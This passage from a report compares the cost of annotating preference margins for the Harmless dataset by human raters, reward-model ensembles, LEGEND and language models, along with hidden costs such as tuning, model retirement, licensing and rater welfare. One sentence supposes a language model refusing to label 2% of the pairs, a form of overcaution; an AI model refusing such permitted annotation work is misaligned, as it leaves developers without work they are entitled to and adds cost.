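A safety-label rule is just as cheap if the dataset already has safety labels. Harmless records only which response the rater chose, so a developer would first have to classify all 24,508 responses as safe or unsafe. OpenAI offers a free moderation model, but its moderation service missed nearly all the unsafe responses in Ji and colleagues' 2024 test. Classifying the responses with a language model would take about 500 input tokens each, which would cost $54 with the leading model and 67 cents with the cheap one.

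### The estimates together

The table assumes that raters cost $10 an hour, each GPU costs $1 an hour, and language models are billed at batch prices. GPU times are for all four GPUs working together.

| Method | Work required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 735 hours | $7,350 |
| One human rater | 245 hours | $2,450 |
| Ten reward models, Llama 2 7B | 15.3 hours on GPUs | $61 |
| Ten reward models, Pythia 410M | 4.2 hours on GPUs | $17 |
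| Three reward models, Llama 2 7B | 4.6 hours on GPUs | $18 |
| Three reward models, Pythia 410M | 1.3 hours on GPUs | $5 |
| One reward model, Pythia 410M | 25 minutes on GPUs | $1.67 |
| LEGEND | 23 minutes on GPUs | $1.53 |
| Language model, one level per pair | 12,254 requests | $32 leading, $0.40 cheap |
| Language model, both response orders | 24,508 requests | $64 leading, $0.80 cheap |
| Language model, two comparisons per pair | 24,508 longer requests | $103 leading, $1.29 cheap |
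| Safety-label rule, labels from a language model | 24,508 requests | $54 leading, $0.67 cheap |
| Safety-label rule, labels already available | Subtraction | $0 |
| Batch average | Averaging during training | $0 |

### Costs that running time hides

A developer needs some human ratings to check whether automatic margins are good. At Feng and colleagues' rates, having three people rate 200 pairs costs $120, more than any automatic method in the table. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Halving that error would take 800 pairs and cost $480.

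Tuning can also cost more than annotation. Sorting LEGEND's projections into a different number of bins takes seconds, but checking whether the new bins work better requires training another reward model. Testing four bin settings on Llama 2 7B, with five runs each to average out chance, would take up to 31 hours on four GPUs and cost $123, about 80 times as much as the original annotation. Human levels and language-model levels need similar tuning, while the batch average has no such setting to tune.

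If a language model refused to label 2% of the pairs, having three people rate those 245 pairs would add $147 to the cost.

Some requests may also go to a different model because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards automatically route many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Developers who use the API have to configure this fallback. Feng and colleagues' count of topics implies that about 130 training pairs in Harmless concern malicious software and security flaws. If a fallback model used the rating scale differently, its margins would not be comparable with the rest, so the developer should record which model produced each label. Anthropic also keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default, which doesn't matter for a public dataset but may rule out annotating private conversations.

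Providers eventually retire their models. Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the annotator in their experiment, and OpenAI marked it as deprecated for fine-tuning in November 2026. A developer who later adds pairs to a dataset may have to label them with a new model. The developer must then either relabel the old pairs or mix two models' scales. Relabelling is cheap, and the human-rated sample can be reused to check the new labels. LEGEND and reward-model ensembles avoid this problem because they run on downloaded models, which no provider can withdraw.

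Legal terms can matter more than price. A provider may restrict the use of its model's outputs to train other models, and this could cover a reward model trained on margins the provider's model annotated. Developers should check the terms before labelling, because a breach could make the whole dataset unusable. LEGEND's code is licensed for commercial use, but the published annotators are not, so a company would have to fine-tune its own.

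The $7,350 for human raters also excludes the harm of reading 12,254 pairs of often abusive or dangerous text. Feng and colleagues warned their raters about the content and obtained their consent. Annotating the full dataset would take each of three raters about six working weeks. A responsible employer would add breaks, shorter shifts and psychological support. Checking a sample of 200 pairs reduces each rater's exposure to four hours.

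### Cost per point of accuracy

Dividing cost by accuracy gained seems a natural way to compare the methods. Feng and colleagues report running times and accuracy for four reward models on Harmless. LEGEND raised accuracy by 2.05 points on average for $1.53, or 75 cents a point. Margins from a single reward model raised it by 0.81 points for an average of $3.07, or $3.79 a point. Margins from an ensemble of three raised it by 1.89 points for $9.20, or $4.87 a point.

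However, these ratios depend heavily on which reward model the developer is training. The table shows two of the four.

| Source of the margin | Pythia 2.8B, gain in points | Pythia 2.8B, cost | Llama 2 7B, gain in points | Llama 2 7B, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −0.71 | $2.73 | 2.34 | $6.13 |
| Three reward models | 1.47 | $8.20 | 2.81 | $18.40 |
| LEGEND | 1.53 | $1.53 | 1.04 | $1.53 |

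For Llama 2 7B, margins from a single reward model improved accuracy more than twice as much as LEGEND's did, for an extra $4.60. Few developers would give up a real point of accuracy to save $4.60. For Pythia 2.8B, the single model's margins reduced accuracy, so cost per point is meaningless. Many of these differences may also be due to chance, and dividing by a small, uncertain gain makes the cost per point even more uncertain.

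The comparison is less reliable for the other methods. No published experiment has trained a reward model on human margins for Harmless. If human margins added half a point, as Meta's did for helpfulness, three raters would cost $14,700 per point, but Meta used different data and a far larger reward model. The gains from the remaining methods aren't directly comparable with LEGEND's either. Qin and colleagues tested GPT-4's levels and the batch average on HH-RLHF as a whole, SafeDPO's main results are shares of safe responses, and Chittepu and colleagues trained chatbots with DPO instead of separate reward models.

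A developer could instead spend the $7,350 on more data. At 20 cents a judgment, it would pay for ordinary choices on about 36,750 new pairs, enough to quadruple the dataset, though someone would still have to generate the responses. Meta dropped margins as its data grew, which suggests that new pairs might be the better purchase.
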